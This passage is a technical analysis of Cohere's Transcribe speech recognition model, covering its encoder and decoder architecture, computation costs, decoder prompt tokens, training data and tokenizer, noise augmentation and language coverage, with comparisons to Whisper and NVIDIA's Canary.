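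*Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (ONNX)*, an export of the model, lists 33 encoder layers (0 to 32) instead of 48, in four files of about 1.3 GB each. The file sizes match that count, since 33 layers at full precision would take about 5.2 GB. But 33 layers are too few for the model Cohere describes. The encoder would have 1.31 billion parameters and the decoder adds only about 170 million, so the whole model would have about 1.5 billion instead of the 2 billion that Cohere states. The encoder's share of the parameters would also fall just short of the "more than 90%" that Cohere reports, while 48 layers would put it at about 92%.

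The developer 01Yassine adapted Transcribe Arabic, the July 2026 fine-tuned version, to Moroccan Arabic. That adapter changes encoder layers 15 to 47, which also supports the count of 48 layers, since a 33-layer encoder has no layer 47. The export's page is therefore either wrong or describes an incomplete encoder.

### Where the computation goes

The parameter count also gives a good estimate of the computation per clip, because almost every weight is used in one multiply-add at each position. For 376 positions, that is about 14.8 billion multiply-adds per block. W_p adds another 0.6 billion because it is applied to every possible distance, and there are nearly twice as many distances as positions. Comparing and averaging the pairs in self-attention adds 0.7 billion. With 48 blocks and about 4 billion multiply-adds for the shortening stage, the encoder needs roughly 780 billion for the 30-second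 announcement. The same method gives about 440 billion for the 1.1-billion-parameter Fast Conformer, close to the 441 billion that Rekesh and colleagues published.

Comparing pairs of positions is therefore less than 5% of the work at this length. Going from fourfold to eightfold shortening cuts the number of pairs to a quarter, but the total work in the blocks falls only by about half, mostly because the large matrices process half as many positions. This agrees fairly well with the experiment by Rekesh and colleagues, where the same change increased the speed by a factor of 1.8.

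It also helps explain why Transcribe can do without the "linearly scalable attention" in the title of the Fast Conformer paper. This optional replacement for full attention lets each position attend only to its 128 neighbours on either side and to one global token that collects information from the whole recording. It raised the longest recording that a Fast Conformer could process at once on an A100 from 25 to 675 minutes. vLLM's code for Transcribe accepts only full attention, which takes little computation for pieces of 35 seconds or less. For the uncut 55-minute earnings call, comparing every pair of positions would take about five times as much arithmetic as all the weight matrices together.

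Keeping the pieces short may still reduce accuracy. On Earnings-21, a set of recorded earnings calls, Rekesh and colleagues measured a WER of 17.65% for a Fast Conformer with full attention that processed the audio in 20-second buffers. A version with local attention and the global token, which processed each call in one pass, reached 11.85%. The one-pass model had extra fine-tuning, which may explain some of the difference. Transcribe may also lose less accuracy, since its pieces are longer and its splitter looks for quiet points. But the gap is large enough to suggest that context from beyond the cut can help with the words as well as the punctuation.

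## The small decoder and its prompt

For the 30-second station announcement, the decoder takes the encoder's 376 vectors and produces at most about 156 tokens of text. It has about 168 million parameters, roughly 8% of the model. Hugging Face documents these dimensions:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 8 |
| Width | 1,024 |
| Attention heads | 8, each 128 numbers wide |
| Feed-forward width | 4,096 |
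| Vocabulary | 16,384 tokens |
| Maximum length | 1,024 positions |

Cohere's decoder has the same dimensions as the one that Hugging Face's documentation page *Canary* (2026) gives for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, a recogniser with about one billion parameters. Cohere seems to have kept the decoder of a model half the size and put the extra parameters into the encoder. The linear layer at the end of the encoder narrows the audio vectors to the decoder's width before they reach the decoder.

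Each decoder layer has a self-attention module for the text, a cross-attention module for the audio and a feed-forward module. With a width of d = 1,024, d² is 1,048,576, and the parameters of one layer add up as follows:

| Part of the layer | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 4d² | 4.20 million |
| Cross-attention | 4d² | 4.20 million |
| Feed-forward module | 8d² | 8.39 million |
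| Three layer normalisations | – | 0.01 million |
| Whole layer | 16d² | 16.80 million |

The decoder's eight layers have 134.4 million parameters. The decoder also has an input table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and an output table, which turns the final vector into one score per token. Each table has 16,384 × 1,024 = 16.8 million parameters, which brings the decoder's total to 168 million.

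OpenVoiceOS's full-precision export of the decoder is 676 MB. At 4 bytes each, 168 million parameters take up 672 MB. The other 4 MB match the size of a table of 1,024 position vectors, which vLLM's code fills with sines and cosines instead of learned values.

Canary-1B-v2 uses one table for both input and output, while Hugging Face's default for Transcribe is two separate tables. A file with one table would be about 609 MB. We can't tell from the file size whether Transcribe shares a table, because export software can write a shared table twice. If Transcribe does share one, its decoder has only 151 million distinct parameters.

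### The ten-token prompt

The decoder predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it needs something to start from. The software supplies ten control tokens, which parakeet-rs lists in its source code:

| Position | Token | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word-boundary mark | Fixed; starts the sequence |
| 2 | Start of context | Fixed |
| 3 | Start of transcript | Fixed |
| 4 | Speaker's emotion | Always "undefined" |
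| 5 | Language of the speech | One of 14 |
| 6 | Language of the text | Same as position 5 |
| 7 | Punctuation and capitals | On or off |
| 8 | Number formatting ("twenty three" becomes "23") | On or off |
| 9 | Timestamps | Always off |
| 10 | Speaker labels | Always off |

These tokens work through ordinary self-attention. The prompt stays at the start of the sequence, so it influences the probabilities at every later step. If the punctuation token is set to off, for example, full stops and capitals should become very unlikely without a separate program to strip them out, because the model learned that transcripts after that token don't contain them.

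In Hugging Face's library, users can set only the language and punctuation. The library keeps number formatting off, while parakeet-rs lets users turn it on. Cohere doesn't document the number formatting option, so it's unclear whether its token has any reliable effect.

The prompt format comes from Canary. OpenVoiceOS calls the two prompts identical token for token, though Hugging Face's page for Canary-1B-v2 lists only nine tokens, without the word-boundary mark. Canary transcribes speech if the two language tokens match and translates it if they differ. Transcribe has both slots but always receives the same language in each. transcribe-rs, another independent program for running the model, lists translation and timestamps as unsupported, and Cohere confirms that the model provides neither timestamps nor speaker labels.

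A token's presence in the vocabulary doesn't show that the model can do what the token's name suggests. According to parakeet-rs, the vocabulary includes about 180 language tokens, but Cohere trained the model on only 14 languages. A programmer could write a prompt that sets English as the spoken language and German as the written one, but Cohere gives no reason to expect a usable translation.

The "start of context" token probably marks where earlier text goes, such as the end of the transcript of a long recording's previous piece. In Transcribe's prompt, "start of transcript" follows immediately, so there is no earlier text. Adding it might reduce errors where the recording is cut, but only if the training examples included earlier text.

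Keeping the unused slots adds very little overhead, because the decoder processes the whole prompt in one pass. Keeping them also makes the model compatible with existing software. OpenVoiceOS ran its export of the model in an unmodified program written for Canary.

### Generating the transcript

After the prompt, each new token needs its own pass through the decoder. One pass works like this:

1. The input table converts the newest token into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the software adds the vector for the token's position.
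2. In each layer, self-attention combines this vector with information from the prompt and the text so far.
3. Cross-attention then adds information from the 376 audio vectors.
4. The feed-forward module transforms the result, and the next layer repeats steps 2 to 4.
5. After the eighth layer, the output table produces a score for each of the 16,384 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
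6. The program appends the most probable token to the text.

The position vectors in step 1 record how far along the sequence a token is. For position p, with i running from 0 to 511, they are

$$P_{p,2i} = \frac{1}{32}\sin\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/1024}}\right), \qquad P_{p,2i+1} = \frac{1}{32}\cos\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/1024}}\right)$$

The encoder's attention uses distances between positions, but the decoder uses these absolute positions. The table has 1,024 rows, which sets the limit on length. The prompt uses ten of them, leaving 1,014 for the transcript.

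In step 3, each cross-attention head compares the query q of the newest text vector with the keys k of the 376 audio positions. The weight on position j is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{128})}{\sum_{m=1}^{376}\exp(q^{\top}k_m/\sqrt{128})}$$

Suppose the text so far is "the last train to". Some heads will probably put their largest weights on the three or four positions where the announcer pronounces "Leeds", since a 250-millisecond word covers about three positions. Self-attention has already added the context of "train to", so "Leeds" should get a higher probability than "leads".

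The formula doesn't force the weights to move forward through the clip. The model has to learn that order from data, whereas CTC models and transducers always process the audio in order. An AED model can therefore skip a passage or return to one it has already transcribed. The weights also add up to one even when the clip contains only noise, so cross-attention has no built-in way to signal that there is nothing to transcribe.

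Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is fast, but it can't undo a mistake. If the program wrongly appends "leads", every later token depends on that word. Beam search, the main alternative, keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the best one at the end, which takes more computation.

If no end marker appears, generation stops at a length limit. Cohere's examples allow 256 new tokens, and parakeet-rs allows 512 by default. The longest piece from the splitter lasts 34.8 seconds and needs about 181 tokens in English at the announcer's pace. Fast speech in a language that needs more tokens per word could exceed 256, and the transcript would then be missing the end of the piece.

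parakeet-rs also stops if the last eight or more tokens exactly repeat the ones just before them, and deletes the second copy. This prevents endless loops, but it can also remove real speech. Station announcers often repeat themselves. If this one said "The last train to Leeds leaves from platform two tonight" twice in a row, the program could drop the second sentence and everything after it in that clip.

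The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. For a 100-token transcript, the decoder processes 110 positions, ten for the prompt and one for each text token. Without the cache, it would reprocess the whole sequence at every step, for a total of 6,060 positions.

The software also caches the keys and values of the audio vectors. Computing them for all eight layers takes about 6.3 billion multiply-adds. Repeating this at every step would take more than 600 billion, compared with 780 billion for encoding the whole clip.

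### Why the encoder gets most of the parameters

With the cache, the decoder needs only about 22 billion multiply-adds to write 100 tokens, less than 3% of the encoder's total. But the decoder's work is much harder to speed up, because it has to finish each text token before it can start the next.

The processor also has to read the decoder's weights from memory again at each step. It reads about 134 million of them, because the input table is only a lookup and the cache already holds the audio keys and values. At 2 bytes per weight, that comes to about 27 GB over 100 steps. The encoder is 11 times the size of the decoder, but the processor reads the encoder's weights only once per clip, a total of 3.8 GB.

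*Aligner-Encoders* (2025) measured how large the effect can be, using an AED model with a 100-million-parameter encoder, 11.5 seconds of audio and a batch of eight clips. The encoder took 32 milliseconds, and the decoder took 8.5 milliseconds per token. For 100 tokens, the decoder would take 850 milliseconds, or 96% of the combined time. The model used beam search with six candidates, and rearranging them took 3.5 of the 8.5 milliseconds. Without that step, the decoder would still have taken 94% of the time.

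The cost grows with the size of the part that generates the text. A hypothetical recogniser whose generating part has 1.7 billion parameters compares with Transcribe's decoder as follows, for 100 tokens:

| | Transcribe's decoder | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use per token | 134 million | 1.7 billion |
| Multiply-adds with those weights | 13.4 billion | 170 billion |
| Weights read from memory, one clip at a time | 27 GB | 340 GB |

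The larger model needs almost 13 times as much computation per token. LLM-based recognisers also usually feed the audio vectors into the language model as if they were tokens. If the clip took up 376 positions, processing them would add 640 billion multiply-adds, although the processor can do these in parallel and many designs shorten the audio sequence first.

The measured differences in speed are smaller than 13 to 1. On the leaderboard, Transcribe was 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-ASR and 1.9 times as fast as Granite. Those tests ran in batches, so the processor could read each weight once per step for the whole batch. The measured time also includes the encoder.

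Shrinking the encoder of an LLM-based recogniser saves little time. In *X-AuT* (2026), the encoder of one such model took 88 of 1,672 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H800 processor. Removing four of its 18 layers cut the encoder's time by 11.4% but the total by only 2.6%.

### Evidence for a small decoder

Cohere says that its small decoder maintains performance, and cites three earlier projects. It doesn't report an experiment with different encoder-decoder splits for Transcribe itself, so those projects are the main evidence that a small decoder doesn't reduce accuracy.

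The first, Distil-Whisper, is a compressed version of OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) copied the encoder unchanged and kept only the first and last decoder layers. They trained the small decoder to reproduce Whisper's transcripts of about 21,000 hours of speech, leaving out clips where Whisper's transcript differed too much from the original transcript.

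The result was 5.8 times as fast as the original on short clips, but its average WER on four test sets from outside the training data was 10.1%, against 9.1% for the original. On long recordings its WER was slightly lower, at 11.6% against 11.7%. It inserted fewer words that nobody had spoken (2.1% against 3.3%) but substituted more wrong words (5.3% against 3.9%).

Gandhi and colleagues also compared several sizes after a shorter training run:

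| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Relative speed | WER outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 1.0 | 5.3% |
| 32 | 16 | 1.9 | 5.4% |
| 32 | 8 | 3.0 | 6.0% |
| 32 | 4 | 4.3 | 6.5% |
| 32 | 2 | 5.8 | 7.4% |
| 16 | 2 | 8.6 | 10.5% |

Removing 30 of the 32 decoder layers added 2.1 percentage points to the WER. Halving the encoder as well added another 3.1 points. With eight decoder layers, the number in Transcribe, the WER rose by 0.7 points. These figures may overstate how much a small decoder raises the WER, because the models started as pieces of a larger one and trained only briefly.

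OpenAI then made a similar change to Whisper large-v3. According to OpenAI's *turbo model release*, the turbo version has four decoder layers instead of 32. OpenAI fine-tuned it for two more passes over the multilingual transcription data used to train large-v3, leaving out the translation data. Across languages, it was about as accurate as the older large-v2, though accuracy dropped more in some, such as Thai and Cantonese. Willison reports in *Whisper large-v3-turbo model* that OpenAI claims turbo is eight times as fast as the large model.

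The change cut Whisper's decoder from 907 million to 172 million parameters, almost the size of Transcribe's, while the average WER on a group of English test sets stayed at 10.1%, according to the *Model Card for Lite-Whisper large-v3-turbo*. When LiteASR, the compression method behind Lite-Whisper, reduced Whisper's encoder from 635 million to about 310 million parameters, the WER rose to 11.3% with the large decoder but to 20.1% with the small one. Compressing a trained encoder is different from training a small one, but the gap shows how much a small decoder depends on the encoder, and it supports Cohere's decision to pair a small decoder with a very large encoder.

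The experiment most relevant to Transcribe also paired a Fast Conformer encoder with a Transformer decoder. In *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models*, Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues (2025) started from NVIDIA's Canary-1B, which has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. They first cut the decoder to four layers, then added eight encoder layers to make up for the loss. The translation score in the table is COMET, where higher is better.

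| Version | Encoder / decoder layers | Parameters | RTFx | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 24 / 24 | 1,018 million | 345 | 82.7 |
| Small decoder | 24 / 4 | 680 million | 1,097 | 82.1 |
| Small decoder, larger encoder | 32 / 4 | 882 million | 992 | 83.5 |

The final version was 2.9 times as fast as the original and translated slightly better. With about the same amount of training, both had an English WER of 6.5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Training the final version longer on more processors lowered its WER to 6.35%.

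These speeds imply that removing 338 million parameters from the decoder saved about 2 milliseconds of computing per second of audio, while adding 202 million to the encoder required about 0.1 milliseconds more. By this rough estimate, the decoder took about 12 times as much computing time per parameter as the encoder.

Training with the small decoder became unstable because of faulty machine translations in the data, which had caused no noticeable trouble with the 24-layer decoder. Żelasko and colleagues suggest that a model with a small decoder may be less resilient to wrong labels. If so, careful data cleaning would be more important for Transcribe.

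Together the three projects are good evidence for Cohere's split, though none tested a model as large as Transcribe. The Canary experiment also covered only four languages and, unlike Cohere's training, began with a pretrained encoder.

### The case for LLM-based recognisers

LLM-based models such as Qwen3-ASR, Granite Speech and Canary-Qwen are cheaper to train, as Cohere acknowledges. The language model has already learned grammar, spelling and which words tend to occur together, so the developer mainly has to teach it to use the audio encoder's output. However, the developer saves this money only once, and then pays more to run the larger model on every recording. Cohere's design makes more sense for a company that transcribes a lot of audio than for a small team that needs a working recogniser quickly.

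The other advantage is knowledge that speech data may not contain. Cohere trained Transcribe on half a million hours of audio, which is at most about 7 billion words, assuming four words per second without a pause. Large language models typically train on trillions. The name of an obscure company or drug is therefore more likely to appear in a language model's training data, which should help when the audio alone leaves the spelling uncertain.

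The leaderboard results from March 2026 give this argument some support. On Earnings-22, a set of company earnings calls full of names and financial terms, all three LLM-based models had a lower WER than Transcribe's 10.84%: Granite reached 8.48%, Qwen3-ASR 10.25% and Canary-Qwen 10.45%. But on AMI, a set of recorded meetings, Transcribe had the lowest WER of the four at 8.15%, compared with 8.44% for Granite and more than 10% for the other two. Transcribe also had the lowest average over all eight test sets, at 5.42%, while the LLM-based models averaged between 5.52% and 5.76%. The models differ in their training data as well as their design, so the language model may not be the reason for the lower WER on earnings calls. The averages show that a recogniser can match these LLM-based models in English without a pretrained language model.

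## Training data, tokenizer and objective

Transcribe had no pretrained language model, so it had to learn spelling and grammar, as well as the sounds of 14 languages, from recordings paired with transcripts. In its documentation, Cohere describes the training method as standard supervised cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probabilities of tokens and doesn't count word errors. The same page describes the focus of the work as "minimizing word error rate", and an almost identical sentence in the model card has "maximizing transcription accuracy" instead. Both phrases probably refer to how the developers chose between versions of the model and its data.

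### The loss and the word error rate

Training repeatedly changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss. This only works if the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and the word error rate (WER) usually doesn't. The recogniser outputs the most probable token, and a tiny change in the weights rarely affects which token that is. The WER therefore stays the same after most small changes and jumps when the most probable token changes, so it can't be used to calculate which direction to move the weights.

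Cross-entropy changes smoothly. For a recording X whose correct transcript has n tokens, the average loss per token is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, X)$$

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, and adds more as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose the correct text is "train to Leeds", with one token per word and no end marker. Early in training, the model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.40. Their losses are 0.11, 0.05 and 0.92, for an average of 0.36. The table follows the last word as training continues:

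| Stage | Probability of "Leeds" | Probability of "leads" | Loss | Output | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 | train to leads | 33.3% |
| Later | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 | train to leads | 33.3% |
| Later still | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 | train to Leeds | 0% |

The loss falls at every stage, while the WER doesn't move until "Leeds" overtakes "leads".

Cross-entropy and WER usually improve together, but they can diverge. Cross-entropy includes punctuation and capitals, which the leaderboard's WER ignores. It also falls when the model raises the probability of a correct token from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the output stays the same. Developers therefore measure the error rate separately, on recordings outside the training data. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned 24 recognisers, including Transcribe, and kept the version of each that scored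 best on a separate set of clips. Cohere hasn't described its own selection procedure, but a similar one would fit its statement about WER.

During training, the decoder's input is the correct preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. When the decoder computes the probability of "Leeds", its input is "train to", even if the model would have chosen "two" as the second token. The decoder's self-attention covers only earlier tokens, so the program can compute the loss for every token in a single pass without giving the decoder the tokens it has to predict. Training on the 30-second announcement therefore takes one decoder pass, while transcribing it takes up to about 150. However, the model gets no practice continuing after its own mistakes.

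Minimum-WER training is a known alternative that does put word errors into the loss. The model generates several candidate transcripts of a clip, and the program minimises their average WER, weighted by probability:

$$L_{\text{MWER}} = \sum_k \hat{p}_k \,\text{WER}_k$$

Here p̂ is the probability of each candidate, rescaled so that the candidates add up to one. With "train to Leeds" and "train to leads" as the only candidates, the early probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 become 44% and 56%, and the expected WER is 18.5%. Expected WER changes smoothly with the probabilities, unlike the WER of a single output. Training on it takes more computation than cross-entropy training because the decoder has to generate the candidates token by token, so developers typically use it as a final stage after cross-entropy training. Cohere doesn't report using it.

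### What "from scratch" means

Cohere says it trained the model from scratch, meaning that the weights started as random numbers. A model with random weights gives each of the 16,384 tokens roughly the same probability, so its loss is about ln 16,384, or 9.7 per token.

The design was not new. The Fast Conformer encoder, the log-mel settings and the format of the decoder prompt all follow NVIDIA's published models.

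NVIDIA started the first Canary's encoder from an existing speech recogniser and only its decoder from random weights. In *Less is More*, Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) found that the model trained faster and gave better results this way than when all of it started from random weights.

Training a speech recognition model from random weights requires a lot of data. Zolkepli trained several designs on 82 hours of speech in 50 languages, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. The versions that started from random weights had a character error rate (CER) at least 60 percentage points higher. Cohere had about 6,000 times as much audio, which was enough to train its model without pretrained weights.

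The published files support part of Cohere's statement. Transcribe's encoder has a width of 1,280, compared with 1,024 for Canary-1B-v2's, so Cohere can't simply have copied Canary's encoder weights. The two decoders have the same dimensions, so their sizes don't rule out copying. Anyone could compare the two models' weights directly, since both sets are public.

### Half a million hours of audio

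Cohere put most of its development effort into data. It trained the model on 500,000 hours of curated recordings with transcripts.

After rounds of error analysis, which looks at the words, accents or recording conditions that cause mistakes, the developers added synthetic data. This can mean synthesised speech. If a model often misspelled drug names, for instance, a speech synthesiser could read sentences that contain them. "Synthetic" can also describe real recordings with machine-written transcripts. Cohere doesn't specify which kind it used, or how much.

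The next step was to filter parts of the data with an internal cleaning program. Its rules are not public, but Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, give a detailed account of similar work at NVIDIA. Granary is an open collection of speech in 25 European languages, with transcripts mostly written by Whisper. Its filters removed:

- clips where the language Whisper detected didn't match the expected one
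- transcripts with repeated phrases or implausibly long words
- stock phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "Thank you very much"
- transcripts with too many or too few characters for the length of the audio
- transcripts with characters from outside the languages' alphabets

Of 1.06 million hours of audio, 643,000 remained. The project also fixed transcripts that stopped before the speaker did. Such transcripts train a model to output the end marker too early.

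Koluguri and colleagues then tested whether stricter filtering helped, using a Fast Conformer with 120 million parameters. The model had an average WER of 12.57% on the leaderboard's test sets when trained on 14,000 hours of their filtered English speech, and 12.68% when trained on 23,500 hours from an earlier, less strictly filtered version of the data. The more strictly filtered set gave about the same accuracy with 40% less audio.

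Cohere then balanced the mix, which means deciding how often the training program draws from each language and source. It calls its methods proprietary. For the first Canary, Puvvada and colleagues used the formula

$$p_s \propto \left(\frac{n_s}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

where n_s is the number of hours in a language and N is the total. Taking the square root gives smaller languages a larger share. Applied to Canary's transcription data, it works out as follows:

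| | Hours | Share of the audio | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63,400 | 77.8% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 6,600 | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| German | 6,100 | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| French | 5,100 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Non-speech | 300 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

At these rates, an hour of French comes up about 3.5 times as often as an hour of English. This stops English from dominating, but too much repetition could lead a model to memorise the smaller sets. Canary's developers applied the same formula to the individual datasets within each language. Cohere had to make many more of these choices for its 14 languages.

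Cohere also checked the audio for overlap between training and test recordings. A model may score better on test clips it has trained on than on new speech. Overlap is easy to introduce by accident because large collections often include copies of smaller ones. Zolkepli found that 151 of 1,250 test clips came from FLEURS, a widely used speech benchmark, including 18 from the FLEURS training set.

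An audio check can also miss a repeated sentence if a different speaker reads it in the training data. Zolkepli removed matching sentences as well as matching audio. Cohere mentions only audio checks and hasn't published how many overlaps it found or what it did with them.

### How the scale compares

| Model or corpus | Hours of audio | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, first version (2022) | 680,000 | Almost 100 languages |
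| Whisper, later version | 5 million | An earlier Whisper transcribed 4 million of them |
| Canary, first version (2024) | 86,000 | Four languages; includes translation data |
| Granary (2025) | 643,000 | 25 European languages; open corpus |
| Transcribe (March 2026) | 500,000 | 14 languages; synthetic data added later |

Transcribe's training set was large but not unusual for its time. It was smaller than Granary, an open corpus from the year before, although Granary has no Arabic, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. NVIDIA's *Now We’re Talking* reports that Canary-1b-v2 was trained on Granary.

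The number of hours of training audio is a poor predictor of accuracy. Puvvada and colleagues measured an average WER of 6.5% for Canary and 7.2% for Whisper large-v3 on seven English test sets, even though Canary was trained on less than 2% as much audio. Whisper's training data covered many more languages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

The amount of data can also vary widely between languages, which a total doesn't show. Granary averages about 26,000 hours per language, but it has 275,000 for English and only 933 for Ukrainian. Transcribe's training data averages about 36,000 hours per language, but it could include far less for Greek or Vietnamese.

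### A tokenizer for 14 languages

Cohere trained its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Cohere took the sample from the same data mix it used to train the model, so the most common pieces of text in its transcripts should have their own tokens.

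The Korean word 떡볶이 (tteokbokki, spicy rice cakes) has three characters, one for each syllable. If the word is common in the sample, BPE may merge 떡 with 볶 and then add 이, making the whole word one token. If it is rarer, it may remain three tokens.

The middle character, 볶, might even be too rare to have a token. Korean has 11,172 possible syllable characters, and a vocabulary of 16,384 also has to cover Chinese, Japanese and eleven other languages. Byte fallback solves this problem. Computers store 볶 as three bytes, written EB, B3 and B6 in hexadecimal, and the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible byte values. The tokenizer can then write the word as five tokens:

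| Piece of text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 떡 | 떡 |
| 볶 | EB, B3, B6 |
| 이 | 이 |

Without the fallback, the model could not output 볶 at all. But decoding is slower, because the decoder needs three steps for that character. An error in any of the three bytes also produces the wrong character or an invalid one.

The first Canary instead used a separate vocabulary of 1,024 tokens for each of its four languages and another 32 for control tokens. Vocabularies of that size would not work well for written Chinese, which has thousands of characters in common use. A shared vocabulary can give more tokens to the languages that need them.

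Byte fallback also makes the model easier to adapt. Zolkepli fine-tuned Transcribe on 50 languages in 11 writing systems without adding any tokens, while NVIDIA's Parakeet needed 746 new ones for characters missing from its vocabulary. Transcribe still had to learn all 50 languages, which were new to it, and Zolkepli had to train their language tags because Cohere never had.

Zolkepli also reports that Transcribe's input and output tables are separate, which means that its decoder has the full 168 million parameters.

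### Adding noise in training

Cohere mixed background noise into its training audio so that the model would work outside quiet rooms. The transcript stays the same, so the model can reduce its loss only by relying on features of the speech that survive the noise. Cohere used noise without speech in it, which avoids adding words to the audio that are missing from the transcript.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes how strong the speech is relative to the noise, in decibels (dB):

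$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

P is the average power, or the mean of the squared samples. Cohere used ratios from 0 to 30 dB:

| SNR | Speech power ÷ noise power | Speech amplitude ÷ noise amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 dB | 100 | 10 |
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 31.6 |

To reach a chosen SNR, the program multiplies the noise samples by

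$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}} \times 10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

Suppose the station announcement has a power of 0.01 and a recording of an idling engine has a power of 0.04. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the program multiplies the engine noise by 0.5, which makes it as powerful as the announcement. For 30 dB, it multiplies the noise by 0.016, which leaves a faint hum. Because the ratio is an average over the clip, quiet sounds such as the final "s" in "Leeds" can be inaudible even when the speech as a whole is 10 dB stronger than the noise.

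Training on noisy speech doesn't teach the model what to do when nobody is speaking, since every clip has words in its transcript. Puvvada and colleagues added 300 hours of noise, music and other non-speech audio to Canary's training data and treated it as a separate language. This significantly reduced invented text but did not eliminate it. Cohere doesn't report doing the same for Transcribe.

### Learning from text without punctuation

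Many speech corpora have lower-case transcripts with no punctuation. Cohere gives Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, as an example. One corpus may transcribe a sentence as "The last train to Leeds leaves tonight." and another as "the last train to leeds leaves tonight", and the audio does not indicate which style to use.

If 40% of the transcripts were lower-case and the prompt did not indicate the style, the model would minimise its loss by giving the lower-case form a probability of about 40% at the start of a sentence. Its style could then vary from one recording to the next. The punctuation token prevents this because it is set to match the transcript in each training example. The model can therefore learn the two styles separately while using all the audio to learn to recognise words.

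Only 47,800 of the first Canary's 81,500 hours of transcribed speech had punctuation and capitals. Discarding the rest would have removed 41% of the total, including 79% of the Spanish audio and 65% of the French.

A team can also restore missing punctuation automatically. For Granary, Koluguri and colleagues used a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, to correct the punctuation and capitals in Whisper's transcripts. If more than 5% of the characters differed, they kept the original transcript in case the language model had changed the words. The prompt switch avoids that risk, but the speech recognition model then has to learn punctuation from less of the data.

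### What Cohere has not published

Puvvada and colleagues described Canary's training in much more detail than Cohere has described Transcribe's:

| | Canary (2024) | Transcribe (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public corpora listed by name; 50,000 in-house hours not described | Multilingual LibriSpeech is the only one named |
| Hours per language | Published | Not published |
| Balancing | Formula published | Proprietary |
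| Optimiser | AdamW, a common method for updating weights | Not published |
| Peak learning rate (step size) | 0.0003, then 0.00002 | Not published |
| Updates to the weights | 225,000 | Not published |
| Hardware and time | 128 A100 processors, under 48 hours | Not published |

Without these details, outsiders can't confirm the 500,000-hour figure, find out whether the people in the recordings agreed to this use, or repeat the search for test recordings in the training data. They also can't tell how much of the model's accuracy comes from the data, which took most of Cohere's effort, and how much comes from the very large encoder. Separating the two would require training the same model on a different data mix, and Cohere hasn't published such an experiment.

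The total amount of computation is also unknown, because Cohere hasn't disclosed how many passes it made through the data. The encoder needs about 780 billion multiply-adds to process 30 seconds of audio, and training takes roughly three times as many. One pass through 500,000 hours would therefore take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ multiply-adds. Cohere states that LLM-based recognisers are cheaper to train, but it hasn't published a total for its own model to support this.

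Cohere names only one training corpus, Multilingual LibriSpeech, and includes that corpus's test recordings in its average error rates for languages other than English. The training and test recordings are separate, but both are audiobook readings, so a model trained on one set has an advantage on the other even if no clip appears in both. A fairer test would use recordings made after the model's release on 26 March 2026, which can't have been in its training data.

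## The fourteen languages

Cohere's training data covered nine European languages (English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch and Polish), four Asian ones (Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese) and Arabic. Cohere calls all fourteen "enterprise-critical". The list leaves out Hindi, Russian and Turkish, as well as 15 of the European Union's 24 official languages.

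Only these 14 of the roughly 180 language tags in the vocabulary appeared in training, so setting the tag to Swedish doesn't enable the model to transcribe Swedish. Zolkepli tested multilingual models on 50 languages with little training data, none of them among Transcribe's 14, and gave Transcribe the English tag for all of them. Transcribe and the other dedicated recognisers with up to a hundred listed languages had average character error rates between 50.3% and 84.9%, and often wrote in the wrong script.

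### Naming the language

The user has to name the language of each recording, and the software puts the matching tag in the prompt. Cohere lists the lack of automatic language detection as a limitation, which Transcribe 2 has since removed. This limitation hardly matters to a company whose recordings are all in one language, but a helpline with callers in five languages would have to sort its recordings first, by hand or with a separate language detector.

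Cohere's developers suggested a workaround in *Auto language detection*, a thread on the model's discussion page. A program would supply only the part of the prompt before the language tag, let the decoder predict the tag, and then run the model again with the complete prompt. They warned that the extra call adds delay. The delay could be short, because the encoder's output doesn't depend on the prompt and a program could reuse it. It's unclear how accurate the predicted tag would be, because the decoder learned to predict tags only if the training loss included the prompt, and Cohere hasn't said whether it did.

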